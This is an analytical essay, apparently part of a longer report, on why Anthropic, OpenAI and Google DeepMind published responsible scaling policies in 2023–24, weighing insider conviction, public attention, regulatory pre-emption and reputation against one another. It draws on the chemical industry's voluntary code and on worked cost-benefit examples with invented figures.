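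Eight of the ten Google DeepMind researchers who co-wrote the extreme-risks paper also appear in the framework's credits. Ho and Farquhar co-wrote the paper and helped develop the framework, and the paper's acknowledgments list three more of the framework's developers. Google DeepMind (2025) credits five people with developing the next version, four of whom had also developed the first. This was a lasting group of specialists, several of whom had been thinking about the problem before the British government asked companies for their policies.

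They had also built tests. At the time of the 2023 paper, Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. According to Dragan, King and Dafoe in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), by the following spring it had tests that focused on models acting on their own and had tried them on its best systems. Expert forecasters predicted future capabilities, and the researchers looked for ways to measure how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed. Barnes's team had been working on the same problem in early 2023.

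Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company had been working on early warning systems for more than a year and would discuss its framework at the Seoul summit the following week. The tests were well under way before anyone scheduled that summit around company policies, but the summit seems to have influenced the publication date. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and did not expect to implement it until early 2025, so it had no obvious technical reason to publish in May.

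Google DeepMind's researchers recommended internal policies in May 2023. Anthropic published one four months later and OpenAI seven months later, but Google DeepMind took a year. That delay is a problem for any account that relies only on the company's researchers. They may have wanted better tests first, but the framework's contributors also include senior Google executives such as Kent Walker and James Manyika, which suggests that approval had to come from well beyond the laboratory.

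The framework Google DeepMind finally published also left out part of what had worried the company's founders. It treated autonomy as a risk of people misusing capable models and listed "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans, as a topic for future versions. The 2023 paper had covered both misuse and misalignment. Dafoe and his colleagues may have started with misuse because it was easier to define and test, and probably easier to explain to the rest of Google.

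### How much the two companies copied

The texts have details in common that neither company is likely to have reached entirely by itself:

| Rule | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute before new tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| Other occasions for testing | At least every three months | Whenever needed to catch a real change in ability | Every three months of fine-tuning |
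| Test of replication | Passing half of a list of related tasks triggers ASL-3 | Surviving and replicating profitably is "critical" | Running copies of itself on rented hardware is a threshold |
| Control over decisions | Board must approve changes to the policy | Chief executive decides; board can reverse | Not specified |

All three companies used effective compute to decide when to test again, and all three tested for some form of ARC's replication scenario. Google DeepMind cited both rivals' policies, as well as ARC Evals' post and the British government's guidance. It took the phrase "Responsible Capability Scaling" from the British guidance. That guidance came out after Anthropic's policy and ARC Evals' post, so a company that followed it could have been copying insiders indirectly.

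The differences show that a company can keep an idea's outline and still change it substantially. ARC Evals had let each lab set its own red lines, and OpenAI set this one close to the point of disaster. Development would have to stop if a model could replicate successfully, but a model that could rent a server and complete a freelance job would score only "medium" for autonomy, and OpenAI could still release it.

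METR has told job applicants that the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon "all credit or endorse" its work on scaling policies. It has also said that several leading labs were building evaluation teams inspired by its research. The claim about credit is accurate for the three companies discussed here, but their acknowledgements differ. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for advice and collaboration, and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. OpenAI's 2023 acknowledgement was only a link, which is evidence that its staff knew the proposal but not that METR helped them write the framework.

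### Whether their own insiders were enough

The insider explanation fits Google DeepMind better than the late date of its framework suggests. One of its founders had long feared AI, its researchers had proposed internal policies, and it was already running tests. It imitated the form of its rivals' policies, but its own people had wanted something similar. OpenAI also had early internal work, including the workshop and the review of GPT-4. However, the person who led its framework arrived after ChatGPT's release, and the company repeatedly presented the policy as a way to meet its commitments to government.

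It is unclear whether either company had enough reason to publish without the surge. Google DeepMind's researchers would probably have written thresholds for internal use by the end of 2024, but the chance that Google would have made them public seems no better than even. The chance that OpenAI would have published seems somewhat lower, perhaps 40 percent, because it could have kept using its existing private review process.

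Both estimates depend heavily on what Anthropic would have done. It probably would have published a policy even with less outside pressure, and safety staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could then have asked their leaders why their companies had none. If Anthropic had kept its thresholds private, those staff would have had to argue for a rule that no competitor had accepted.

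## Public attention as leverage for safety advocates inside the labs

Safety staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not adopt a scaling policy themselves. They had to persuade executives, and the surge in public attention may have helped them do it. If so, the two rival explanations are both partly right, since insiders wanted the policies and public attention made executives easier to persuade.

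Leverage here means outside attention that people inside a company use to get something they already wanted. Suppose a cook has asked for a better extractor fan for years, and the restaurant's owner buys one the week after a newspaper reports on kitchen fires. The article was leverage if the cook showed it to the owner and couldn't have persuaded the owner without it. If the owner read it at home and would have bought the fan even if the cook had never asked, the article was outside pressure but not leverage.

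At an AI company, leverage could work in four steps:

1. Attention makes it costly to have no policy, because reporters, officials and customers start asking what the company would do with a dangerous model.
2. Staff who want a policy can cite those questions to colleagues and directors who don't share their fears.
3. Evaluators find it easier to hire people, raise money and get access to models, so their proposals become more practical.
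4. Leaders become willing to publish what they had only discussed.

There is good evidence that leaders spoke more openly in 2023, but much less evidence that staff used public attention to win arguments inside their companies.

### Leaders speak in public

Until March 2023, Anthropic followed the motto "show, don't tell" and mostly published research. The growing awareness of AI that made its March essay "timely" probably affected when outsiders learned of its plan for capability thresholds. It may not have affected the plan itself, if Amodei and Christiano had already discussed thresholds in late 2022.

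The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction risk released on 30 May, was an attempt to make such openness easier. According to its preamble, people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If ten executives privately fear a catastrophe but each expects the other nine to laugh, none of them may propose an expensive safeguard. A public list of their names could make them more willing to propose one, even if nobody's opinion of the danger changed.

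Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directed the center, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. Some of those behind it had already done so publicly. Legg had given public estimates of the risk in 2011, and Anthropic had written about halting AI progress two months before the statement. But the list put many senior people on record together. Besides the three chief executives, it included Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its chief technology officer Mira Murati. Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika also signed, and Google DeepMind credited all three in its framework a year later. This overlap doesn't show that the statement led to the framework, but anyone who had publicly ranked the risk from AI with nuclear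 war would have found it awkward to argue that the company needed no plan.

Far fewer people at the leading labs had signed the open letter in March, which called for a six-month pause. Falseto (2023) named three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, among the signatories. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed (Fortune, 2023). Employees of leading labs who signed the March letter were asking their own employers to pause work, whereas the May statement called for no specific action. Hendrycks told Roose that his group had deliberately avoided a long list of proposals.

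Leaders were therefore more willing to admit the danger than to accept an immediate, expensive remedy. Scaling policies suited them because a company could acknowledge the danger now and stop only if its tests later gave it a reason to.

### Arguments inside the companies

In her early-2023 talk, Barnes said that people had often dismissed worries about AI as science fiction a few years before, but that she had seen much less of this recently. She expected safety arguments to become still harder to resist as researchers described the risks more concretely. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier may have contributed, but she attributed the change to the risks becoming clearer.

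Barnes also thought that labs might agree to conditional promises even if they disagreed with safety researchers about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models to be decades away loses little by promising to act when one appears. The Anthropic founder responsible for the company's computing power later described using the same argument with outside partners. When they doubted that AI would advance quickly, he could tell them that extreme safety measures wouldn't be necessary until it did. This argument doesn't depend on public alarm and may work better on people who aren't alarmed.

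Insiders had won colleagues over without the public's help before. Years earlier, while at Google, Dario Amodei worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described the subject in terms ordinary AI researchers would accept. One of the founders recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, to build support for publishing it. He thought the paper mattered more for building consensus than for the problems it listed. However, executives have much more reason to resist a rule that might delay a product than to resist a paper.

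Safety staff at OpenAI could point to worried senators, but colleagues who wanted fewer restrictions could cite less careful competitors. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, Steven Adler, the former safety researcher who helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities, described a "pretty big schism" over GPT-4. Some staff mainly asked whether people could use the model to do harm, while others worried that releasing it would start a race, however safe it was. Adler also recalled that when a rival allowed some use of its models without a particular safeguard, OpenAI considered this in deciding whether to do the same.

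OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes itself as "one more way" of meeting the voluntary commitments the company made in July 2023. Safety staff could have used those commitments to argue for thresholds, since it is easier to ask executives to keep a public promise than to make a new one. But executives could have decided by themselves that the commitments called for thresholds, and no published memo or minutes show who made the argument.

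Safety staff did not get everything they wanted, whatever leverage they had. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, wrote on leaving in 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. Stein-Perlman collected his remarks with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI hoping that it would behave more responsibly as its technology advanced. Outsiders could easily see whether OpenAI had a policy, but not how much computing power its safety researchers received. That may be why public attention did more to get a framework published than to get those researchers resources.

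Employees who can't safely talk to outsiders have trouble using public attention as leverage. Some staff later tried to make speaking out easier. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling on AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public, according to the Sun Journal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

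### Hiring and support for evaluators

The British government provided the clearest practical help. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million AI taskforce, as Computer Weekly reported. On 7 September, twelve days before Anthropic's policy took effect, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a partnership with ARC Evals to assess, before the British summit, risks just beyond the abilities of existing models. Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board.

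When the taskforce's chair arrived in June, the government department that housed it had one researcher specialising in the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of such experience between them, with members from DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere. AI companies had already promised the taskforce deep access to their models. A lab that ignored a small nonprofit in 2022 would have found that harder to do once the nonprofit was working with a government.

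Still, this support came too late to explain how ARC Evals started. Barnes had been hiring since the summer of 2022, and her team had tested GPT-4 and Claude before the taskforce existed. Attention also made researchers more expensive. The taskforce described its recruits as some of the hardest people in the world to hire because of the "huge wave of attention and money" going into AI.

Adler himself seems to have moved into evaluations because of his private knowledge of GPT-4 and a persuasive colleague, with little influence from the public. He told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4, once OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, impressed him and left him "vaguely frightened" about where the trend was leading. After working on the model, he joined Jade Leung's team because her ideas about the longer-term future inspired him.

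### How Karnofsky proposed to use the opening

Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready* on 27 October 2023, five days before the British summit. People had asked whether he would prefer a pause, and his answer is the fullest account from that year of how an advocate close to the labs thought about the opportunity that public attention had created.

In *We're Not Ready*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if such AI arrived fairly soon on the current path. If everyone shared his views, the world would pause general improvements in AI, as well as work on the hardware and algorithms behind them, with regulation to enforce it. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only part of one:

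- Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others.
- A temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve algorithms and hardware, so AI would advance extremely fast once the ban ended.
- Loosely enforced rules might drive careful people out of AI development and leave it to careless ones.

Like METR, he saw scaling policies as a compromise that more people could support, including those who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead. He thought that once people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could revise the conditions later.

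Karnofsky had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. He said that current models had since become good enough to teach researchers a great deal about safety, and that he could no longer rule out a somewhat larger one being catastrophically dangerous. He attributed his change of mind about the risk to the technology, but he chose his proposal with public and political opinion in mind, as we would expect of an insider if the leverage explanation is right.

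Some readers thought he was asking for too little. One commenter cited surveys suggesting that a strongly enforced global pause would have considerable public support. Another was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4's release. But a third doubted that the public would support a pause that included hardware, because it could effectively dismantle large chip companies.

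If the first two were right, advocates close to the labs gained less from the surge in public attention than they could have. What they asked for also helps distinguish their influence from the public's, because the policies the labs eventually published looked much more like the advocates' proposal than like an immediate halt.

### Insiders as a source of the attention

Insiders at the labs contributed to the surge in public attention, which began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) credited the release with greatly advancing public discussion. He argued that releasing systems gradually gave people and institutions time to adjust, and helped OpenAI bring others into the conversation. Public awareness was thus one of the stated benefits of OpenAI's approach. However, OpenAI hurried the launch because of a rumour about Anthropic, so it does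 not seem to have been a campaign to warn people.

People connected to the labs also helped turn public attention to catastrophic risks. Without that shift, the attention would not have led to scaling policies. Roose reported fears that chatbots would spread misinformation and eliminate millions of office jobs, but neither fear would lead a company to test whether its model could copy itself.

Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised it. In February, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter quoted this statement in support of a pause and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

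In May, Altman asked the Senate to consider requiring licences for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with internal and external testing before release. He mentioned ARC's test of GPT-4 as an example of outside evaluation. Staff of rival labs also made public statements together that month. Employees of all three companies published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with Christiano and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute listed Bengio among the pause letter's most prominent signatories. The statement on extinction risk followed at the end of the month.

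Ideas from people close to the labs could therefore return to the labs as outside pressure. ARC tested GPT-4, Altman described the test to senators, and two months later companies promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. OpenAI then published a framework partly to meet its promises to the government, and some of what it had promised came from people close to the labs.

This complicates the thought experiment of removing the surge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab had a 90 percent chance of publishing a policy by the end of 2024 and would have had a 50 percent chance without the surge, so the surge appears to add 40 points. Suppose also that if ChatGPT had been just as popular, but lab leaders had signed no statement and asked legislators for nothing, the chance would have been 75 percent. Insiders speaking out would then account for 15 of the 40 points,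 and attention that would have arisen without their warnings would account for the other 25.

ChatGPT belongs with the 25 points even though a lab made it. A company can release a popular product without fearing a catastrophe, so the attention ChatGPT attracted didn't result from the beliefs that the insider explanation relies on. The statement and the joint paper did result from those beliefs, at least for those signatories who had held such fears for years. Insiders probably influenced what the attention focused on more than how much of it there was.

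### Telling leverage from plain pressure

The best evidence of leverage would be an internal draft that executives ignored before the surge in public attention, then adopted with few changes once outsiders started asking questions. No such draft is public. The closest available evidence is the strategy Barnes described in early 2023. She wanted to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, get friendly labs to sign up, and then ask officials to make the standards mandatory. She expected people to be glad to use work somebody else had already done.

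Barnes was planning for an opening, as Kingdon's advocates do, but she did not have a finished policy waiting for one. ARC Evals was still changing its proposal during 2023, and so was Anthropic. Other evidence can help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Expected with leverage | Expected with plain pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on the idea | Before outsiders ask | After outsiders ask | Barnes proposed thresholds in September 2022; no company draft that old is public |
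| Content of the policy | What safety staff wanted, softened | Roughly what officials requested | All three companies used thresholds and tested for replication |
| Arguments made to executives | Staff cite outside attention | Executives respond without prompting from staff | Unknown |

The content of the policies suggests that public attention gave safety advocates inside the labs leverage, because officials who wanted reassurance had already accepted much less in July. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the British government asked companies about capability scaling that autumn, though insiders may have influenced even that request.

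Public attention would have mattered least as leverage at Anthropic, where the people who wanted a policy ran the company and attention mainly gave them a reason to publish sooner. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff had been working on dangerous capability tests since at least February 2023 but needed approval from executives with other priorities. The leverage that attention gave these staff probably explains the two companies' decisions to publish better than public pressure alone, but the internal discussions that could confirm this were private.

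## Avoiding regulation and competing for reputation as rival motives

Anthropic pledged capability thresholds in March 2023, before the White House announced its voluntary commitments or the British government asked for safety policies. Its final policy also went further than the White House commitments. This supports the insider argument's fifth premise, about action without outside pressure. But a company could also adopt a scaling policy to get ahead of regulation or to look safer than its competitors, even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

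### Self-regulation under the threat of law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that consumers must organise and lobby to get a law passed, and will do so only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. A company can deter them from lobbying by giving them some of the benefit in advance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law against a factory's smoke would be worth $10 million to the people living nearby, and that campaigning for it would cost them $6 million. They would campaign and come out $4 million ahead. If the factory first installs a filter worth $5 million to them, the law would add only another $5 million, so they don't campaign. They come out $5 million ahead instead of $4 million, and the factory avoids a stricter rule. But if a news story cuts the cost of campaigning to $3 million, the same filter is no longer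 enough to prevent a campaign, and the factory has to offer more.

Voluntary measures meant to pre-empt regulation can therefore be substantial, and companies are likely to offer more as the threat grows. In support of this, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by the growth of conservation groups.

In 2023, ChatGPT had the same effect as the news story. It made voters and officials care about AI, so the theory predicts that AI companies would offer more than they had in 2022, and they did. The insider explanation also predicts this increase, because the models had become more capable too.

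Companies can have other selfish reasons to restrain themselves. Innes and Sam (2008) list several that economists have proposed to explain why companies voluntarily cut pollution, such as avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. A company may also want a stricter law if complying would cost its rivals more. An executive who calls for regulation is therefore not necessarily putting safety ahead of profit.

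### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The American chemical industry's trade association created a code called Responsible Care in 1989. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

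Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

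King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that joined were larger, better known, more focused on chemicals and dirtier than others in the same business. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a model that controlled for fixed differences between firms.

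Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected more fully for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar non-members.

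King and Lenox suggest how such a code could do harm. When companies respond to criticism in their own ways, outsiders can learn something from the differences. A code that both good and bad companies sign hides those differences behind a "smoke screen", and after an accident a company can cite its membership to show that it was careful. They thought a voluntary code might need informed outsiders with the power to punish members. The nuclear power industry's code seems to have worked better, and it was backed by a government regulator.

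These studies measured what the code achieved, and a code can fail even if its founders were sincere. But some evidence does bear on motive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe.

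The first scaling policies shared the main weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, because companies set their own thresholds and no outsider could punish them for breaking a promise. But Anthropic, a fairly small company, published its policy alone, whereas a trade association wrote Responsible Care for an industry whose reputation had already collapsed. Anthropic also committed to act if a test gave a specified result, which is harder to satisfy with a token effort than a general duty to improve.

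### A worked example

A company's decision to adopt a policy can be written as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let C be the policy's cost to the company, including the risk of an expensive pause. Let p₀ be the chance of a strict law without the policy and p₁ the chance with it. L is what the law would cost the company, and R is the value of the policy to its reputation. A company that cares only about profit adopts the policy if

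C < (p₀ − p₁) × L + R.

Suppose the policy costs $100 million, a strict law would cost $3 billion, and the policy lowers the chance of that law from 10 percent to 8 percent. The lower chance is worth 0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million. If reputation adds $20 million, the benefits come to $80 million and the company does not adopt the policy. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.)

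Now let V be the amount of money the founders would give up to have the policy, because they think it makes a catastrophe less likely. The condition becomes

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L + R + V.

If V is $30 million, the benefits rise to $110 million and the company adopts the policy. The founders' conviction changes the decision here because the other two benefits had already covered most of the cost. Other combinations give different results:

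| Situation, in millions of dollars | Less risk of law | Reputation | Conviction | Total | Adopts at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, no conviction | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | No |
| Surge, some conviction | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 | Yes |
| Stronger threat of law, no conviction | 120 | 20 | 0 | 140 | Yes |
| No surge, some conviction | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | No |
| No surge, strong conviction | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | Yes |

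In this example, insiders are an independent cause only if their conviction is worth more than $100 million. If it is worth between $20 million and $100 million, neither the insiders nor the surge is enough without the other.

The result also depends heavily on the cost, which was probably low in 2023. Anthropic did not expect its policy's difficult constraints to matter for another year or two. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that labs are much more willing to sacrifice possible future value than value they already have. If the cost in the example falls to $25 million, either the conviction worth $30 million or the $60 million from reducing the risk of a law is enough by itself, so a company's adoption of a policy is little evidence of its motive.

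### What governments asked for in 2023

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, alongside Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, made the voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the privacy group EPIC. The companies promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity. The White House attached no penalties to the commitments, which it called "an important first step" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

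Companies had reason to think that binding rules might come next. Alongside the commitments, the administration announced that it was developing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that such rules would take time, and that the commitments might serve as a framework for later government action.

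The White House's request for promises may have been a sign that the threat of regulation was weak. Earlier economists had treated voluntary agreements as a cheap way for companies to pre-empt regulation that was otherwise likely. But Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, shows that governments may use them as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. If the White House asked for promises because it could not get a law through Congress, the companies had less to gain by pre-empting one.

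The British request dealt more directly with scaling policies. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked companies for their policies in nine areas of safety, for use in discussions at the government's November summit, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The UK Government listed responsible capability scaling first. Six companies published their answers on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

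Donelan had made the request in September, according to CADE's *Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, among top AI firms sharing safety policies*. Anthropic's policy took effect on the 19th of that month, so the request may have come shortly before or after it. Anthropic had already been planning its policy for months, so the formal request could have affected when it was published but came too late to explain most of the contents. Officials may have raised the subject privately before then.

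Government pressure alone doesn't explain which companies adopted scaling policies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft faced the same official requests as the companies that did. They had signed the White House commitments and answered the British government, but had not published scaling policies by May 2024.

#### Anthropic's ambiguous sentence

In its answer to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was heartened by the government's support for responsible capability scaling and would like all developers of the most advanced AI to adopt such policies. It added, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy".

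"This" could refer to the government's support, in which case outside attention helped get the policy published, or to Anthropic's wish for other developers to adopt such policies, in which case the company was describing its own strategy. The second reading is more natural because the wish comes immediately before "this", and it fits the founders' later account of wanting rivals to copy the policy. But Anthropic was replying to an official request and may have been happy to let the government take some credit. Either way, the sentence explains why Anthropic published its policy, not why it wrote one.

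### The charge that the policies weakened stronger demands

Some people who feared AI as much as the insiders did thought that scaling policies would help companies avoid a pause or a strict law. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, argued this in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023). He wrote that companies in other dangerous industries first state how much risk is acceptable and then show that their actual risk is lower. American nuclear regulators, for example, require that a reactor design suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years.

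Anthropic had described some dangers only as "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Forecasters and safety researchers whom Campos consulted put the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction at well above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. ARC Evals' proposal let a developer continue past its own limits if its rivals were more dangerous. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and also objected to it, because every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones.

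Campos expected companies to press governments for a weak version of these policies, arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation. He thought officials would probably accept it because it suggested they did not have to choose between progress and safety. He wanted the companies to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and state that governments should not use them as law.

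Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was more concerned about the effect on safety researchers. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a debate with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" because it left the most important decisions for later. He and Greenblatt thought Anthropic had roughly a 60 percent chance of working out its tests and some safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first.

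Habryka worried about the other 40 percent, the case in which the policy won over leaders in AI safety and got critics "off of Anthropic's back" but never amounted to much. He feared that by then so many researchers would depend on AI companies for their careers that hardly anyone could object.

Dario Amodei's remarks on a podcast on 6 October 2023, which a commenter quoted below Hubinger's post, gave the critics some support. Explaining the policy, he described releasing AI as fast as possible and pausing it as two extremes, and said that a pause "doesn't make much sense to me either". Another commenter responded to this kind of argument by saying that a moratorium becomes less realistic each time a group like Anthropic or ARC dismisses it as unrealistic, but was not convinced that anyone was weakening the debate on purpose.

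#### The advocates' replies

Christiano agreed with much of the criticism. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that people could fairly complain that a remaining 1 percent chance of extinction was not "responsible". He thought a global, enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further.

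Unlike the critics, he expected published policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show regulators what companies already did and make serious precautions look legitimate. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought the policies would make regulation harder. He admitted that he was no expert, but he had the impression that policy specialists broadly agreed with him and that there would probably be less action without voluntary policies.

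Hubinger had a more detailed plan, in which companies would adopt scaling policies, governments would turn them into law, and the law would eventually require developers to show that they understood how a dangerous model worked before scaling further. He thought governments were good at regulating an industry when 80 percent of companies had accepted a standard and the rest were ignoring it. He also thought a general call for a pause gave officials nothing specific to enact, and that anyone who wanted a pause should specify the condition for ending it and ask for that condition in a scaling policy.

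Replying to Campos, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought they disagreed about whether governments would get more chances to improve the rules, and he expected many such chances as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there was too little time to rely on later improvements.

Greenblatt replied to Habryka that a written policy gives employees something to cite when they object or blow the whistle. He was more cynical in a later review of the debate, where he thought that companies probably would not pause unilaterally, and that the hope for voluntary policies was that they would build consensus and encourage work on safeguards.

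The critics may be right about the policies' effects even if they are wrong about the authors' motives. Christiano and Hubinger both had ties to Anthropic, but they openly asked for binding rules, which suggests they were not trying to prevent them. Their support is weaker evidence of what the companies wanted, since a company can adopt an advocate's proposal for its own reasons. California and the European Union have since passed laws in this area, so the policies did not prevent legislation, though without them the laws might have come sooner or been stricter.

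### Voluntary standards as a draft of the law

Beth Barnes had the same ambition as Hubinger several months earlier. Her early-2023 talk laid out a plan in which friendly labs would sign standards and governments would then make them mandatory. She cited nuclear energy and gene editing as fields where regulation had clearly had a large effect. She was unsure whether such effects were good, but she hoped a finished standard would keep the law focused on the real danger.

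This tries to shape the law, so it is a kind of regulatory pre-emption. But a company trying to escape regulation hopes its voluntary promise will take the place of a law, whereas Barnes was treating the promise as a draft of one. She also had no AI product to protect.

If, under the plan, the policy makes a strict law 2 percentage points more likely, the $60 million benefit in the worked example becomes a $60 million cost. A company that cared only about profit would reject the policy unless it expected the new law to replace a harsher one or to hurt its rivals more than itself. Either is possible, because a law based on capability tests would be milder than an immediate pause and would suit a company that already ran such tests. Evaluators and companies could therefore support the same standard while hoping for different laws.

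ARC Evals wrote in September 2023 that it wanted policies that would reliably prevent dangerous situations without being "unduly burdensome". Critics understandably distrusted this language, because a lobbyist would say the same thing as an advocate who needs labs to sign up. Barnes's talk is better evidence of her aim because she was explaining her strategy to sympathetic listeners before any lab had published a policy.

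### Signals to staff, customers and rivals

A company can also use a policy to show that it is more careful than its rivals. This works only if the policy would cost a careless company more than a careful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth $40 million. Complying costs $10 million for a careful company, which has already built most of the safeguards, and $60 million for a careless one. Only the careful company adopts the policy, so outsiders can tell the two apart. But if nobody checks, the careless company can pretend to comply for $5 million. Both companies then adopt the policy, which is the "smoke screen" that King and Lenox describe.

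Employees are probably the hardest audience to fool. A researcher who fears AI and is choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI has a reason to read their policies closely, and once hired may see whether colleagues follow them. Customers see much less, and Anthropic assured them that its policy would not change how they used Claude, so it could appeal to them with a reputation for safety without inconveniencing them.

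By publishing a policy, a company shows rivals that it is willing to accept limits, which may make it easier for them to do the same. It can also embarrass them into copying the policy, as Anthropic hoped to do through a "race to the top". Hubinger, who had helped write Anthropic's policy, wrote in October 2023 that he had heard "positive signals" from other labs and thought they might publish policies of their own "with sufficient pressure". He was therefore not counting on conviction alone at other companies.

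King and Lenox found that well-known companies and those focused on chemicals joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care program more often, which suggests that such companies care most about reputation. General Electric made many chemicals, but people did not think of it as a chemical company, so the industry's bad name hurt it less. Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended almost entirely on AI, published scaling policies before Google DeepMind, whose parent company had many other products. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also had other large businesses and took longer still.

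Reputation therefore explains the order in which the companies adopted policies about as well as founders' control does. It explains less well why Anthropic came before OpenAI. OpenAI was far better known in 2023, and the best-known company usually has the most to gain from improving its industry's image, as Du Pont did in chemicals. Anthropic may have cared more about its own image than the industry's, since safety was its main distinction.

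### Where the motives lead to different behaviour

Any of these motives could lead a company to publish a policy in autumn 2023, with a summit approaching and rivals watching. They differ more in how strict a policy they would lead it to choose. Suppose a loose policy costs $20 million and a strict one costs $100 million. Outsiders can hardly tell them apart, so the loose one brings $60 million in benefits from a better reputation and a lower risk of a law, and the strict one brings $80 million. A company that cares only about profit would choose the loose policy, since it would gain $40 million from that and lose $20 million on the strict one. Founders who also value the strict policy at $70 million for its own sake, and the loose one at $5 million, would choose the strict one, for a net benefit of $50 million rather than $45 million.

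Conviction should therefore show most clearly in strict rules that few outsiders would notice:

| Behaviour | Avoiding law | Reputation | Conviction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
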